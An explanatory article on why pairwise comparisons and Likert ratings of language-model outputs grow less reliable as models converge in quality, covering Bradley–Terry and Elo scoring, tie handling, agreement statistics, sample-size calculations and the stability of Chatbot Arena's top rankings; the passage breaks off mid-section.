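# Why pairwise comparisons and Likert ratings become less reliable as language models approach one another in quality

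## How human judgements are turned into model rankings

Many of the tasks people give language models, such as writing an explanation, a letter or a summary, have no single correct answer to check against. To find out which models do these tasks best, researchers and companies ask people to judge the answers, then combine thousands of judgements into a ranking. Two forms of judgement are common. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or calls a tie. In a Likert rating, a person scores one answer on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. Both methods easily distinguish a good model from a poor one, but they become less reliable as the models approach one another in quality, partly because of statistics and partly because of how people judge.

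### One prompt, two good answers

Suppose someone asks why leaves change colour in autumn. Model A's answer explains in four sentences that the tree stops replacing its green chlorophyll, that yellow pigments present all summer then show through, and that some species also make a red pigment in the last weeks. Model B's answer is twice as long, with headings and a friendly tone. It covers the same points and adds which weather gives the brightest reds, but it includes the false claim that the red pigment has been in the leaf since spring.

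An annotator is any person who judges outputs, whether a paid expert, a crowd worker or a voter on a public site. The same annotator can rank the same two answers differently depending on the method used. An annotator asked to compare A and B may well choose B, which is fuller and easier to scan. When asked to rate them, the same annotator reads one answer at a time and perhaps gives each a 5, which is a tie. A rating is an absolute judgement because the annotator measures each answer against a standard held in mind rather than against another answer. In a third method, error-span annotation, the annotator marks each stretch of text that contains an error and grades its severity. Here the clause about the red pigment counts against B and nothing in A is marked, so A wins.

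Translation researchers have the most developed schemes for marking errors. Outside translation, evaluators often use a rubric, a list of criteria, fixed in advance, for adding or deducting points. Some replace the annotator with an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores other models' answers. A comparison can also include an absolute judgement. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, they can choose "both are bad" as well as "A is better", "B is better" or "tie" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

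### Why comparison has seemed easier

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the site asks visitors to compare responses because it is hard to set a consistent grading standard across so many different people. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), on an earlier generation of dialogue systems, similarly argues that rating requires an evaluator to keep one standard steady from item to item, while a comparison involves only the two items at hand. Comparison also removes the effect of differences in strictness. An annotator who never gives more than a 3 and another who never gives less than a 4 can never give an item the same rating, but they may agree on every comparison.

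Writers on the subject usually trace the argument to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a model of what happens when someone compares two specimens of handwriting. The impression each specimen makes fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the judge prefers A whenever A's momentary impression exceeds B's. How often that happens depends on the distance between the two typical impressions, divided by the spread of the difference:

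√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here the σ's are the sizes of the two fluctuations and r is the correlation between them. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which makes r positive, and the effect of the mood cancels out of the difference between them. It would not cancel if the judge rated the specimens on different days. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which one fine specimen lowers the judge's opinion of the other. For complex material such as handwriting, he thought it safe to set r to zero, which removes the advantage of a shared mood.

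Thurstone's 1927 article models how people compare things but doesn't prove that they compare better than they rate, although *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that cite it for that claim. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) objects that the literature on school assessment rarely supports the claim with anything beyond Thurstone and another psychologist, Donald Laming. Laming's *Relativity in Human Judgment* (2025) does report a large difference for pitch. Listeners who hear two tones together in one trial can tell apart about 2,000 steps of pitch between 100 and 8,000 hertz. Listeners who had to identify single tones, 25 seconds apart, managed the equivalent of about five without error.

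Tones of that kind differ in only one respect, whereas two answers to a prompt differ in dozens and take minutes to read. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs report a concern that judges comparing two long scripts may fall back on the internal standard that comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. Still, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that comparison often yields higher agreement than scoring from 1 to 5. In 16 school-assessment exercises that Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs cite, the reliability coefficients for comparison ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than is usual for essay marking. Part of that advantage comes from having many judges look at each script, instead of the one or two used in ordinary marking, and some research suggests that the coefficient overstates reliability.

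### From votes to scores

For two models, the result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one wins against the other. A leaderboard may hold dozens of models, many of which have rarely been compared with each other, so its makers need a way to put them all on one scale. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). It gives each language model a single strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 2, A wins 60% of the time.

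Leaderboards generally report the logarithm of strength, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. If Δ is A's score minus B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A model with a 400-point lead has odds of 10 to 1 of winning a vote. The 400 is a convention, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out that changing it affects neither the fitted probabilities nor the order of the models. A 100-point lead gives an expected vote share of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%, the figure *RSI Arena* (2026) quotes. A 10-point lead gives 51.4%. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves these percentages unchanged because they depend only on the differences between scores.

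To fit the model, software searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. The fit also uses indirect evidence. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, those results inform the estimate of A against C even if the two were never compared directly. The original Elo procedure instead adjusts two scores after each contest, by a fixed step multiplied by the gap between the result and the prediction. With a step of 10, a favourite with a 64% chance gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a defeat. Updating this way suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years, but for models that stay fixed, it makes the final scores depend on the order in which the votes arrived. *am-ELO* (2025) attributes unstable evaluations to this updating. Chiang and colleagues moved Chatbot Arena from Elo updates to a Bradley–Terry fit to get better statistical estimates.

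The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a single score, so it describes the 1,225 pairwise win probabilities among fifty models with only 49 free parameters. It cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a limitation that Fang and colleagues illustrate with Rock–Paper–Scissors. Such cycles are unlikely among models that are far apart in quality, but when all the win probabilities lie within a few points of 50%, modest differences in what each model does well would be enough to create one.

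### What to do with ties

The Bradley–Terry model also does not account for ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three arena datasets in which ties made up roughly 30 to 40% of the votes. The simplest approach is to drop ties and fit the model only to votes that name a winner, as *What Wins a Vote?* does. Another is to count each tie as half a win for both sides, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) attributes to Chatbot Arena. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this a common heuristic and prefers statistical models that give ties their own probability.

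Two statistical models that allow for ties date from the 1960s and 1970s. In Rao and Kupper's model, the judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. In Davidson's model, a tie gets a share of the probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, and one adjustable parameter sets how common ties are overall.

The choice affects the published gap. Take 100 votes between two models, with 40 for A, 30 for B and 30 ties:

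| Treatment of the 30 ties | Calculation | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 40 wins out of 70, or 57.1% | 50 |
| Half a win each | 55 wins out of 100, or 55% | 35 |
| Rao–Kupper | threshold fitted to 40, 30 and 30 | 38 |
| Davidson | tie parameter fitted to 40, 30 and 30 | 50 |

Model A leads however ties are counted, but its lead is 35 or 50 points depending on the method, so a win rate means little unless its author states how ties were counted. With more than two models, the treatment of ties can also change the ranking. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) reports that when every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model gives the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Public leaderboards seldom compare every pair equally often.

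Both tie models predict more ties as two scores converge. Tang and colleagues found almost no sign of this in 106,000 votes. Even in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps between models, ties were only 4 to 11% less likely. The prompt mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 votes, with prompts graded by a language model, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Chatbot Arena deliberately pairs models of similar performance, which narrows the range of gaps in which a trend could appear. Even so, a tie may be better evidence that the question was easy than that the models are equal. Ameli and colleagues found that a single tie parameter fitted Chatbot Arena's ties badly, with errors above 10%.

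### How far annotators agree

Inter-annotator agreement is how often, or how closely, different annotators give the same judgement on the same item. The plainest measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators coincide. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each pick the left-hand answer half the time, they would agree on 50 pairs in 100 by chance. Agreement on 60 gives a kappa of 0.20. The correction for chance is largest when one verdict dominates. If two annotators each give a 5 to 90% of the answers and a 4 to the rest, chance alone produces 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), and an observed 85% yields a kappa of only 0.17. Ratings that cluster on one score can therefore show high percentage agreement even when kappa is close to zero.

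Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing judgements, and on an ordered scale it can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. A low value may mean that the annotators were careless or that the two answers were so alike that there was little basis for choosing between them, and neither statistic can distinguish these causes.

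### Reliable in what sense, and close in what sense

"Less reliable" can mean that a repeated judgement would come out differently, or that a fresh set of votes would change the whole ranking. For single judgements, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test in which one person judged a pair of answers and a different person judged the same pair in reverse order. Their verdicts were markedly inconsistent, more so on the harder items. A ranking can still be repeatable when individual votes are not, because if 52% of voters prefer model A, a large enough poll will nearly always put A first.

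Both kinds of repeatability are forms of reliability. Validity is whether a measurement reflects the quality it is meant to measure, and collecting more votes cannot establish it. In the leaf example, if voters reward headings and length, more votes will make B's lead more certain even though B gets the pigment wrong. High agreement does not rule this out. Yang and colleagues warn that raters may converge on surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

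In education, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs criticised the idea that expert comparisons are inherently valid. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied that they had never held this view and that validity needs testing case by case. One test is whether the scores match another measure of the same thing, as when Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agree well with expert votes. Another is whether the scores are independent of things they should not measure. Jones and Inglis report that when judges compared pupils' mathematics, numeracy predicted the results for both secondary and primary pupils, but writing skill predicted them only for primary pupils.

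Two models can be close in average quality even when their individual responses differ clearly. One may write better code and the other better letters, so that annotators agree on every pair and the overall win rate is still near 50%. The difficulty is then in measuring the overall difference, because a small difference in quality moves the vote only slightly from an even split, as Thurstone observed in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, and takes many votes to detect. Aggregation can also rank one system above others that are equally good. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, simulated three programs that guessed at random. Three standard accuracy measures scored them equally, but the Bradley–Terry ranking favoured the one that had taken part in more comparisons. A computer scored those comparisons, so the result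 concerns the aggregation and not human judgement.

Models' outputs can also be close in wording and content, which affects each judgement separately. *Compare without Despair* (2024) proposes a measure of how distinguishable two models' outputs are on a given prompt. In two summarisation tasks with three annotators, low values were linked to less consistent human ratings. Similarity can also help. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites an old finding from the psychology of choice that people tell similar options apart more sharply, which is usually explained by correlated noise. By Thurstone's formula, if the two fluctuations are equal and the true difference is a fifth of the standard deviation of either, 56% of judgements favour the better answer when the fluctuations are uncorrelated, and 62% do when their correlation is 0.8. Two nearly identical answers are easy to judge if they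 differ by one wrong date, but hard to judge if they are paraphrases with the same facts.

Finally, two models' scores can be close because most of their ratings are at or near the top of the scale, which hides differences between them. This is called a ceiling effect. If nearly every answer earns a 5 on a five-point scale, two models may average 4.8 and 4.9 even if one is much better, because annotators cannot rate its answers higher than 5. Similarly, a rubric cannot separate two answers that both meet every criterion. Pairwise comparisons have no maximum score, so an annotator who would rate both answers 5 can still prefer one. Collecting more ratings makes the two averages more precise but does not recover the differences that the scale cut off.

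## How many judgements it takes to detect a small difference

Suppose model A would win 52% of the votes if every potential voter took part. An evaluator sees only a sample of those votes and has to decide whether a narrow lead in the sample is real or due to chance. A standard formula gives the number of votes needed, which grows very quickly as the models get closer in quality.

### From a lead to a number of votes

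Let p be A's true win rate among decisive votes, those in which the judge picks a winner, and let n be the number of decisive votes sampled. If the models were equal, p would be 0.5 and A's share of the sample would fall near 50%, with a standard error (the typical distance between the sample share and the true share) of 0.5/√n. By convention, the evaluator declares a difference when A's share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, because equal models would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time (the 5% significance level). The evaluator therefore declares A better when its share exceeds 0.5 + 0.98/√n.

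If A's true win rate is p, its share of the sample scatters around p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). The evaluator also wants a good chance of detecting the lead, conventionally 80%. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. For the share to pass the threshold 80% of the time, p must lie 0.84 standard errors above it:

p − 0.5 = 0.98/√n + 0.84√(p(1−p))/√n

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (0.98 + 0.84√(p(1−p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

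NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, derives the same formula for checking whether a factory's share of defective products has changed. For votes between two models, it gives these numbers:

| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Standard error with 1,000 votes | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 1.55 points | 194 |
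| 55% | 35 | 1.57 points | 783 |
| 52% | 14 | 1.58 points | about 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 | 1.58 points | about 19,600 |

The third column shows that votes between close models are hardly any noisier than votes between distant ones, but the lead is smaller. With 1,000 votes, a 60% win rate is more than six standard errors above an even split, compared with only 0.6 for a 51% win rate. Because the formula divides by the square of the lead, halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. For 80% power, that number is about 2 divided by the square of the lead. For 90% power, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) replaces the 2 with 2.63, which means about a third more votes.

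Ties increase the number of votes needed. If 30% of votes are ties, the evaluator must collect about 7,000 votes to get 4,900 decisive ones. Counting each tie as half a win still requires about 7,000. It makes the scores less spread out, which lowers the number needed, but it also shrinks A's lead, which raises the number by more.

Detecting a small difference takes even more judgements if close models tie more often. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and found a median tie rate of 11.4%. Among pairs whose win rates were within 10 points of 50%, the median was 21.1%. But Tang and colleagues found almost no such trend, and Lee's close group contained only a few pairs, so it is uncertain how many extra judgements ties add.

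### When annotators make mistakes

The table assumes that every vote goes to the better answer in the pair. Suppose instead that annotators pick the wrong one 20% of the time, at random. Model A has the better answer in 52% of pairs and keeps 80% of those votes, and it gains 20% of the votes in the other 48%:

0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.512

At a 20% error rate, A's 52% win rate appears as 51.2%, and the number of votes needed rises from 4,900 to about 13,600. An error rate of e multiplies A's lead by (1 − 2e), which divides the number of votes needed by (1 − 2e)². The evaluator needs about 7,700 votes at 10% error and about 30,700 at 30%.

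Random mistakes of this kind never change which model is ahead in the long run, so more votes can always make up for them. But treating disagreements as random mistakes is a simplification, since experts who disagree often have reasons.

An evaluator can have three people judge each pair and take the majority verdict, which cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. The evaluator then needs only 7,800 pairs, but three votes per pair brings the total to about 23,500 votes. If new prompts are cheap and the aim is only to find out which model is better overall, spending each vote on a new pair of answers is more efficient.

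### When votes repeat one another

The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. If a hundred people judge the same two answers, the evaluator learns a great deal about those answers but little about how the models would do on other prompts. If one annotator who likes long answers judges a hundred pairs, that preference affects all hundred verdicts. In both cases, the effective sample size (the number of independent votes that would be equally informative) is smaller than the number of votes collected.

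If votes come in groups of m and any two votes in a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the actual number of votes divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose a benchmark has 80 prompts with 60 votes on each, or 4,800 votes in total. If the correlation within a prompt is 0.1, the divisor is 6.9, and the votes are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. More votes on the same 80 prompts would add little, because the effective sample size can never exceed 80/0.1, or 800. The evaluator would need more prompts to detect a 52% win rate.

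Lee calculates a worst case in which every vote is correlated with every other. Detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes 1,051 independent votes, but with a correlation of just 0.001, no number of votes would be enough. Prompts don't create anything close to this worst case in Chatbot Arena, because visitors write their own. In Lee's data, over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, and allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference. Lee did not check for correlation between votes by the same visitor.

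An evaluator who treats each rating as coming from a new person can badly underestimate how many ratings are needed. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used a dataset in which people had rated the toxicity of social media comments in batches of 20. They simulated one model whose ratings matched the human ones and another with 30% of its ratings altered at random, then tested how many human ratings it took to tell the two apart. When the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, 500 ratings were enough on most measures. When it kept each batch with its own raters, as in the real data, four of the eight measures required 2,500. The fivefold rise is approximate because the simulation tried no sample sizes between 1,000 and 2,500, and rating toxicity is a different task from choosing between two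 chatbot answers.

### Near the top of a rating scale

For ratings, the evaluator compares two averages instead of testing a share against 50%. The number of ratings needed per model is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s_A² + s_B²) / d²

where d is the gap between the average scores and the s's are the standard deviations of each model's scores. Take two models whose underlying quality differs by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If annotators could report any number, the evaluator would need 175 ratings per model.

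Now suppose raters must round their scores to a whole number from 1 to 5, so that anything above 4.5 becomes a 5. If a model's underlying mean is 6, its typical answer is a full point above the top of the scale.

| Weaker model's underlying mean | Answers rated 5 (weaker, stronger) | Gap between average scores | Ratings needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7%, 12% | 0.29 | 191 |
| 5 | 69%, 79% | 0.13 | 303 |
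| 6 | 93%, 96% | 0.035 | 807 |

Rounding has little effect in the middle of the scale. Near the top, the visible gap between the models falls from 0.29 to 0.035, even though the real gap is still 0.3. The scores also become less spread out, as *Under my umbrella*, a paper on the statistics of rating scales, explains for any bounded scale. A smaller spread makes a given gap easier to detect, but here the gap shrinks faster than the spread, so detecting it takes more than four times as many ratings.

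If annotators instead compare the same underlying impressions directly, and the two impressions fluctuate independently, the better model wins 58.4% of the time wherever the pair lies on the scale. The evaluator then needs 276 comparisons, or 552 readings, since each comparison involves two answers. Rating takes 382 readings when the weaker model's mean is 3, 606 when it is 5, and 1,614 when it is 6. On these assumptions, rating needs fewer readings in the middle of the scale, and comparison begins to need fewer at about the point where most answers earn a 5.

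Evaluators of synthetic speech already face this problem. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) notes that listeners' ratings saturate near the top of the scale, and uses pairwise comparisons instead. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, combined ratings with rankings. Eleven language models wrote subject lines for 23 counselling emails. Because ranking all eleven at once had proved too demanding, nine assessors (five counselling professionals and four AI systems) first sorted the lines into Good, Fair and Poor, then ranked them within each category.

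Averaging ratings has another weakness that more data does not fix. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that an annotator may not see the steps on a scale as equal, and that an average can then reverse the annotator's preference. Suppose an annotator considers a 3 useless, a 4 good and a 5 slightly better, with values of 0, 8 and 10. One model always earns a 4, while another earns a 5 on 60% of prompts and a 3 on the rest. The second model has the higher average rating, 4.2 against 4, but its average value to the annotator is 6, compared with 8 for the first.

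### Small wins and rare disasters

A comparison records which answer won but not by how much. To test the effect of this, Levtsov and Ustalov ranked the same systems in two ways. One ranking used a global score for each system, such as its accuracy over a whole test set. The other came from comparing the systems' outputs pair by pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. In these tests too, a program decided every comparison by checking which output was closer to the correct answer.

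In one experiment, nine systems estimated the probability that a comment was toxic. One, XGBoost, gave only 0 or 1, so whenever it was right, it beat systems that had estimated, say, 0.97. XGBoost had the lowest accuracy of the nine, 75%, but came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking because its many tiny wins outweighed a smaller number of large losses.

When Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every system's output to 0 or 1, this advantage vanished, but 88% of comparisons became ties. The ranking then agreed well with accuracy (rank correlation 0.93), but the scores bunched together, and the top two systems had strengths of 0.122 and 0.121. With only 12% of comparisons producing a winner, even a 55% win rate, which takes 783 decisive votes to detect, would need about 6,500 comparisons.

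A smaller share of ties did less harm to the ranking. In simulations with five text-generating systems, the rank correlation between the comparisons and the average scores was still 0.8 when half the comparisons were ties. This suggests that the broad order was preserved, but systems next to each other in the ranking may still have been misordered, since swapping two separate pairs of neighbours among five systems gives a rank correlation of 0.8.

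Rare, severe errors had a different effect. Levtsov and Ustalov took six systems that rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment and made a damaged copy of each by adding long random strings to 5% of its outputs. By average edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the correct text, one system, MICE, ranked second of the twelve and its damaged copy eighth. In the Bradley–Terry ranking, MICE was fourth and its damaged copy sixth. A ruined output counts as one lost comparison, the same as an output only slightly worse than its rival.

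The same arithmetic applies to human votes. If 5% of A's answers are disastrous and always lose, and A wins 52% of the rest of its comparisons, its overall win rate is 49.4%. An evaluator would need about 54,500 votes to detect that A is behind.

The average is more sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the damaged MICE was mediocre throughout or good 95% of the time and useless for the rest. Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that global scores can underrate strong systems that make occasional severe errors. For someone choosing a model to check drug doses, though, a heavy penalty for such errors may be appropriate. Ratings from 1 to 5 limit the penalty, because an answer can lose at most four points, however harmful it is. If 5% of answers drop from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.2.

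### Earlier warnings and later work

Well before chatbots became popular, researchers were running evaluations too small to detect modest differences. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 comparisons of human-rated systems from papers at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and three ratings per item was the most common design. They simulated such experiments with realistic variation among items and raters. In the more typical of their two scenarios, an experiment with three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale's length, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

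Card and colleagues also warned that when a small study does find a significant difference, it tends to exaggerate its size or even get its direction wrong. In the 52% example with 200 votes, A's share must reach about 57% to count as significant, so any significant result in A's favour makes its lead look more than three times as large as it is. Such a study finds a significant difference less than a tenth of the time, and about 6% of those findings favour the wrong model.

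*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) adds that better models may differ less often or more subtly, so evaluators would need more judgements to tell them apart. It also cites evidence that treating ratings as evenly spaced numbers, as most papers do, further reduces statistical power.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, used human scores from 0 to 100 for 261 translation systems to estimate how much better annotators would help. Even a perfect annotator, who always gives a translation the average score that people would give it, would need at least 10,000 judgements to detect a one-point difference between two systems, because every system translates some sentences better than others. In the 2019 Chinese–English competition, the top five systems were less than three points apart.

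Wei and Jia concluded that an automatic metric, which scores a translation by its similarity to a reference translation, can sometimes pick the better of two close systems more reliably than people can. The metric has built-in errors, but its scores vary much less than human scores, which are right on average. Across their translation data, the metric BERTScore was as accurate as 600 human judgements per system. This assumes that the crowd workers who supplied most of the human scores were right on average, and Wei and Jia acknowledge that professional linguists notice things crowd workers miss.

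Later work applied similar calculations to votes. Six of Lee's 34 Chatbot Arena pairs had win rates within 10 points of 50%, and the typical pair among them needed about 500 decisive votes for 90% power. Lee also proved that when the difference between two models is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing votes among the prompts can substantially reduce the number needed. Choosing the prompts carefully might help more, and Lee argues that MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, makes differences easier to detect because verdicts vary less from prompt to prompt. The evidence is mixed, since the median lead in Lee's data was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than on Chatbot Arena (32.1).

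A ranking can be close to the final one while the order of similar systems is still uncertain. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, about 200 raters were enough for a ranking of five systems to reach a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from the full data. But swapping two adjacent systems lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.9, so an average of 0.95 could mean that one pair was in the wrong order half the time. The study advises caution about small differences between nearby systems.

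Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the lead and then the number of votes the full evaluation needs. In Lee's example, model A wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies a full study of 731 votes. However, the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 42% to 70%. A pilot of that size can reveal a large difference, but it cannot distinguish a lead that takes 700 votes to detect from one that takes 20,000.

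## Chatbot Arena: how firm the order of the top models is

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has far more votes than any evaluation described so far. On 22 November 2026, it had 9,241,799 votes on 427 language models (Arena, 2026). But its best models are so close together that the votes only partly determine their order.

### From a visitor's vote to a rank

Visitors write their own prompts, compare two anonymous answers, and pick one, call a tie or mark both as bad. When Zheng, Sheng and colleagues announced the site in *Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild with Elo Ratings* (2023), they counted only votes cast before the visitor saw the models' names.

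The rules for choosing pairs have changed. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every public model usually has the same chance of appearing, but new and leading models appear more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. The software reweights the votes to offset the uneven pairing, then fits a Bradley–Terry model.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval. If votes came independently from an unchanging mix of visitors and prompts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the score the model would reach with unlimited votes. Arena uses the intervals to calculate a rank spread, the best and worst rank a model could have. The best rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

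### The top ten in November 2026

The 22 November ranking has no intervals, so the last three columns below come from an earlier Arena table, from about mid-November, that did not include two of the models.

| Model | Company | Score, 22 November | Interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 | ±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 | ±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
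| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,512 | – | – | – |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,512 | ±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 | ±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 | ±4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,503 | ±3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,502 | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1,502 | ±5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1,501 | ±4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |

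On the Elo scale, the leader's 7-point advantage over second place gives it an expected win rate of 51.0% against that model. Its 26-point advantage over tenth place gives it an expected win rate of 53.7%. The models from third to tenth lie within 11 points, so the third should beat the tenth about 51.6% of the time.

The top models were even closer in early September 2026, when the first three scored 1,507, 1,505 and 1,504, with intervals of about ±5, and the top ten spanned about 15 points. A 2-point lead corresponds to a 50.3% win rate and a 15-point lead to 52.2%. Detecting a 2-point lead in direct comparisons would take about 237,000 decisive votes, by the formula in the previous section. The whole site, with more than 400 models, gained only about 50,000 votes between the rankings that Arena published on 18 and 22 November.

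In the mid-November table, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 1,526 to 1,522. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, nearly three times the 4-point lead. Both models were clearly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, whose interval lay entirely below theirs. The order was much less certain further down, where Gemini 3.8 Flash, then ninth, had a rank spread from 4th to 20th.

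Rank spreads are conservative because they compare one end of a model's interval with the opposite ends of its rivals' intervals. If two models each have an interval of ±5 points, their intervals overlap whenever their scores are less than 10 points apart, although the margin of error on the difference is only about 7. An 8-point gap would therefore be significant if those were the only two models of interest. But checking every pair in a top ten takes 45 comparisons, and at the 5% level about two of them would look significant even if all ten models were equal.

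### When the order of the votes changed the ranking

Some of the instability in early rankings came from Elo updating rather than from the voters, because Elo gives recent votes more weight than old ones. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 contests between two models, shuffled the results into different orders, and recalculated the scores each time.

When the better model won at least 60% of contests, its lead was stable. When it won close to 50%, the two models' scores kept crossing, and the order of the votes could decide which model finished ahead. Averaging the scores over at least 100 shuffles of the votes largely solved the problem.

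The size of the effect depends on the size of each adjustment. With a step of 16, one of those Boubdir and colleagues tried, the gap between two closely matched models keeps fluctuating around its true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points. A model that wins 51% of the time has a true lead of 7 points, so it finishes ahead in only about 55% of orderings. A model that wins 60% of the time has a true lead of 70 points and finishes ahead in about 90%.

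A smaller step reduces the fluctuation but makes the scores slower to reach their proper values. In another simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, three models started at 1,400. Model A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With a step of 1, C finished above B, 1,361 to 1,343, even after averaging over 100 shuffles. B's score had fallen as it lost to A, but C met only B, and its score had not yet fallen below B's. With a step of 16, B finished above C, 1,341 to 1,333.

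Boubdir and colleagues present this as a failure of transitivity, the principle that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. But the simulated votes contained no cycle. The procedure failed to recover the order built into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that people's preferences among similar models form cycles.

In December 2023, when the site had about 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, Chiang and colleagues adopted a Bradley–Terry fit, so the ranking no longer depended on the order of the votes. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that scores updated after each vote never settle on the true values, whereas a fit to all votes at once does if true values exist.

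### Two votes out of 57,477

A Bradley–Terry ranking can still depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they used a shortcut from statistics:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
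2. Take the leader and its closest rival, and estimate how much each vote in the data contributes to the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes that help the leader most.
4. Fit the model again without them and check whether the order has changed.

A vote's contribution depends largely on how surprising it is, so the most influential votes tend to be upsets. If a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the result differs from the prediction by 0.95, compared with 0.5 when a model loses to an equally strong opponent. Every reversal that Huang and colleagues report is real, because the last step repeats the full calculation. But the shortcut can miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order, so their counts are upper limits on the number of votes needed.

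Removing two votes from a public dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4-0125-preview had been first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. In the two removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b in 43rd place and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in 45th. A language model that Huang and colleagues used as a judge rated both verdicts as untypical of user preferences. Removing three votes was enough to swap the models in fifth and sixth place.

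Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other leaderboards and on two sports:

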